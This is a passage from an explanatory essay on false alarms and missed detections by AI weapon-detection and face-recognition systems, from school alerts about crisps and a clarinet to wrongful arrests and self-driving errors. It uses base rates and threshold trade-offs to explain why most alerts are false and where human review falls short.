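It is unclear what the software responded to. An Omnilert spokesman told Griffin (2025) that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people. Allen, whom police showed the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy. The inspector general emphasised the hand more. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators described an unidentified item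 that stuck out slightly beyond the student's fingers, at an angle, near his hip. Many of the guns in the software's training pictures probably appear with hands in that position, which would make the hand a spurious cue. A description of one picture can't establish that, so somebody would have to film the same pose with an empty hand and see whether the alert recurs.

Staff corrected the wrong label within two minutes, and the harm came mainly from how the correction was communicated. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

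The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that at least one of them will miss its cancellation. If each recipient had a 2% chance of missing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would miss it is 6% with three recipients and 26% with 15 (1 − 0.98^15). This illustrates why the inspector general asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds another of the report's findings, that the district loses control over the alert once police are involved.

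The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen, who is Black, and his family dispute the finding. The inspector general's reasoning shows only that race isn't an input. A program can still raise false alarms more often for one group, for instance if it handles dark skin poorly in dim light. Ruling that out would require counting false alarms by race.

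The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. These changes affect how people pass on alerts, but they don't make the software better at recognising crisps. Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed. Hoodline (2025) reports that another Omnilert alert in November brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, where a search found no weapon.

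The four students sued on 17 November 2026, and their complaint gives only their side of events. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials, according to *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*, a summary by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations.

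### A clarinet in Florida and a gun in Nashville

Seven weeks after the Kenwood alert, a similar system sent police to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. The system, made by ZeroEyes, also scans camera footage and has people check each alert. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer searched classrooms for a man in camouflage with a rifle. Dispatchers then told him that they had looked at the picture more closely and the rifle might be a band instrument. He found a student with a clarinet in the band room.

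The student had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. According to the police report WKMG obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he wore a tactical vest as well as the camouflage and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The headlines left most of this out, which made the error look sillier than it was. The system might not have flagged the clarinet if he had been wearing a T-shirt.

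"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," said Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. The label was wrong, because the object was a clarinet, but Alaimo was defending the decision to send police on the evidence available. Whether that decision was right depends on how likely it was that the object was a gun and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

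The companies' successes are hard to count. ZeroEyes told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. In a statement to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company described more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Flagging a realistic toy is reasonable, but including toys in the total obscures how many dangerous situations the system caught. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. That is good evidence that such systems sometimes work, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many guns passed the cameras unnoticed and how many harmless objects the system flagged.

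Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detection system performs, in schools or elsewhere. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that no federal agency tracks how widely schools use these systems.

The worst recorded failure was a missed gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Omnilert's software was running but issued no alert before the shooting. The company told Undark that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software, and that it has since advised schools to switch detection on for all eligible cameras. It has also reportedly said that he was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. On either account, the failure was due more to camera coverage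 than to the software's ability to recognize a gun.

A survivor of the shooting sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that Omnilert had advertised "unparalleled reliability". After the shooting, the company reportedly dropped such language and added a warning about false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Guns are so rare in front of school cameras that even an excellent detector will mostly flag other things. If a district had 7,000 cameras, about as many as Baltimore County has, and each produced one false alert per 1,000 days, the district would get seven false alerts a day.

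One false alert in 1,000 days is a very low rate for a single camera. If the software examines one frame per second, it processes 86.4 million frames in that time. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures are far too few to measure an error rate that small.

Suppose also that a real gun comes into view ten times across the district in those 1,000 days, and that the software detects eight of them. Then 8 of the 7,008 alerts, or one in 876, would be real, even if the software had no defect.

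The inspector general found that Baltimore County's district had received thousands of alerts since 2023. At seven a day, two years of alerts would total about 5,100. Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of what the software flagged before it reached the district, and fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts required police notification. So of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

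The lawsuit uses the last figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general did, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figure can also be misread in the other direction, because an alert that required a call to the police didn't necessarily involve a real gun.

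Rarity also explains how a program can report 90% for a bag of crisps without a gross malfunction. The relevant rule is

odds of a gun after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × how many times more often guns get that score than harmless objects do

If software is trained and calibrated on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, a score of 90% means that guns get this score nine times as often as harmless objects. If only one in 10,000 objects in students' hands is a gun, an object with that score has about a 9 in 10,000 chance of being a gun, or roughly 0.1%. Whether Omnilert corrects its scores for the rarity of guns matters a great deal, because a principal who reads "90%" will think the object is 90% likely to be a gun.

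A district can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will miss more guns. The next table is also invented and covers the same 7,000 cameras, 1,000 days and ten guns.

| Threshold | False alerts per day | Guns caught | Guns missed | False alerts per gun caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 9 | 1 | 3,889 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 875 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 50 |

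The school safety consultant Kenneth Trump described the same trade-off to Blad, though he was talking mainly about entrance scanners. Schools that lower the sensitivity get fewer false alarms but risk missing weapons. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better detector or a better camera angle.

Where to set the threshold depends on the costs:

raise the alert if probability of a gun > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed gun)

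If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as asking somebody to check a picture, the software should request a check whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 0.01%. If missing a gun is only 20 times as bad as sending armed officers to confront a child, the police should wait until the probability exceeds 4.8%. People will disagree about both ratios, but any sensible choice makes the second threshold much higher than the first. When the true probability is 0.1%, somebody should check the picture, but the police should not send armed officers.

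Alaimo says that police chiefs and superintendents want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". That is a sound policy for showing someone a picture, but using it to dispatch police gives too little weight to the harm a police response can do, as it did to the students at Kenwood.

### A face on a bus and faces in police files

In 2018, a camera system at a crossing in Ningbo, China, recorded the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker and put her picture on a public screen. She hadn't been there; the camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. The system identified her correctly but mistook a printed face for a person. The city's traffic police deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system to prevent a repeat. They didn't publish a test, so it is unclear whether the upgrade covers other printed faces. The obvious remedy is to check for depth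 or liveness.

Mistaken matches in face searches have led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a blurry still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. A detective then put that photograph in a line-up of six, and a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft picked him out.

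Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. This time the victim himself had picked her from a line-up after a face recognition search. The woman in the security footage wasn't visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

After a face search, a line-up is no longer the independent check it is supposed to be, because the program has already searched a huge gallery for the people who most resemble the offender. If the offender isn't in the gallery, the line-up contains an innocent person selected for that resemblance and five people who weren't. An honest witness with an imperfect memory is then likely to choose the innocent look-alike.

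Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated in 2020 that facial recognition software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. His figure was a guess about blurry stills from crime scenes, on which programs do far worse than on passport portraits. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. Such counts cover only the cases that became public, and nobody knows the total number of searches.

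Under a settlement that Williams reached in 2024, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or put the matched person in a line-up without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Face recognition programs have also become much more accurate since 2020, but they still fail on twins and very large galleries.

### Signs on billboards, and marines in a cardboard box

A stop sign on a billboard has the same shape, colour and lettering as one at a junction. Drivers have posted videos of Tesla's driver-assistance software slowing for a stop sign on a billboard. A driver's video from 2021 shows a Tesla's screen filling with traffic lights because the lorry ahead was carrying switched-off ones. In a 2024 video, Waymo's driverless cars stopped for a man at the roadside wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. This was a deliberate test, but nobody had digitally altered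 the cars' camera images.

Programming a car to ignore every sign that isn't on a post would be dangerous, because road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs that drivers must obey. The car has to work out who is holding the sign and why, which is harder than recognising it. Those early videos are poor evidence about Tesla's current cars, because in 2024 the company began replacing much of the software used in them with a neural network trained on recordings of people driving. Repeating the same drives, rather than relying on a driver's video of one success, would settle whether the current cars make the same errors.

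In the most serious case investigated, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which made wrong labels less dangerous but no less frequent.

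People can also fool a detector without technical knowledge. In a 2023 book, the military analyst Paul Scharre retells a story from an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect marines by having the marines walk around in front of its camera. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

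The story fits what is known about shortcuts, since a detector trained only on walking people has seen no examples of somersaulting ones. But it is second-hand and comes without data. It doesn't show how well the detector recognized marines who walked up to it normally that day, or whether a few more days of training with boxes and branches would have solved the problem.

### When human review catches the error

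Nearly every maker and police force in these cases answers criticism by saying that people check the software's output. The alert figures from Baltimore County partly support this defense. Omnilert's monitoring service removed 96% of the flags, and district staff stopped almost all the rest. Without these checks, the police would have received hundreds or thousands of times as many calls. The county allocated $560,000 a year for the monitoring, or about $5 per student.

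At both Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, the first reviewers missed the classifier's error. Omnilert says its staff forwarded the Kenwood alert "within seconds". District staff then looked at the same material and cancelled the alert in under two minutes. At Lawton Chiles, in Florida, ZeroEyes' reviewers, whom the company hires for their military or police experience, confirmed the clarinet as a gun. People who later looked more closely at the same picture suspected it was an instrument. In both cases the picture contained enough information to correct the label, but the first reviewers were working in a hurry.

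Haste is probably not the only reason. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer will lean towards agreeing when a computer has reported a gun and seconds may matter. Reviewers also have an incentive to agree, because they may be blamed for deaths if they dismiss a real rifle, while forwarding a picture of a clarinet causes only embarrassment. Forwarding every doubtful picture is useful as long as the next person knows that the pictures are doubtful and doesn't treat the alert as confirmed by an expert.

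Experience with face recognition software doesn't seem to be enough to prevent errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked people to find a passport applicant in lists of similar faces that a program had selected. Participants were wrong more than half the time when the faces were of adults. Passport officers who used the program in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so careful training helps, though even the examiners made many mistakes.

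Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, also uses Omnilert, but sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that the district had had no false positives. But he also said that his team had sent principals pictures of flagged students and phoned parents about toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count a toy as a false positive. Charles County is also smaller, so it should get fewer alerts. Still, a phone call to a parent about a toy gun is a much better outcome than Kenwood's.

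The students' lawyers propose changes that don't require a better classifier. They want dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. They also want responding officers to be told that the report came from an AI alert. Knowing this might have made the officers at Kenwood slower to draw their guns.

Human reviewers see only what the software selects. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that reviewers can only remove false alarms and can't find guns the software missed.
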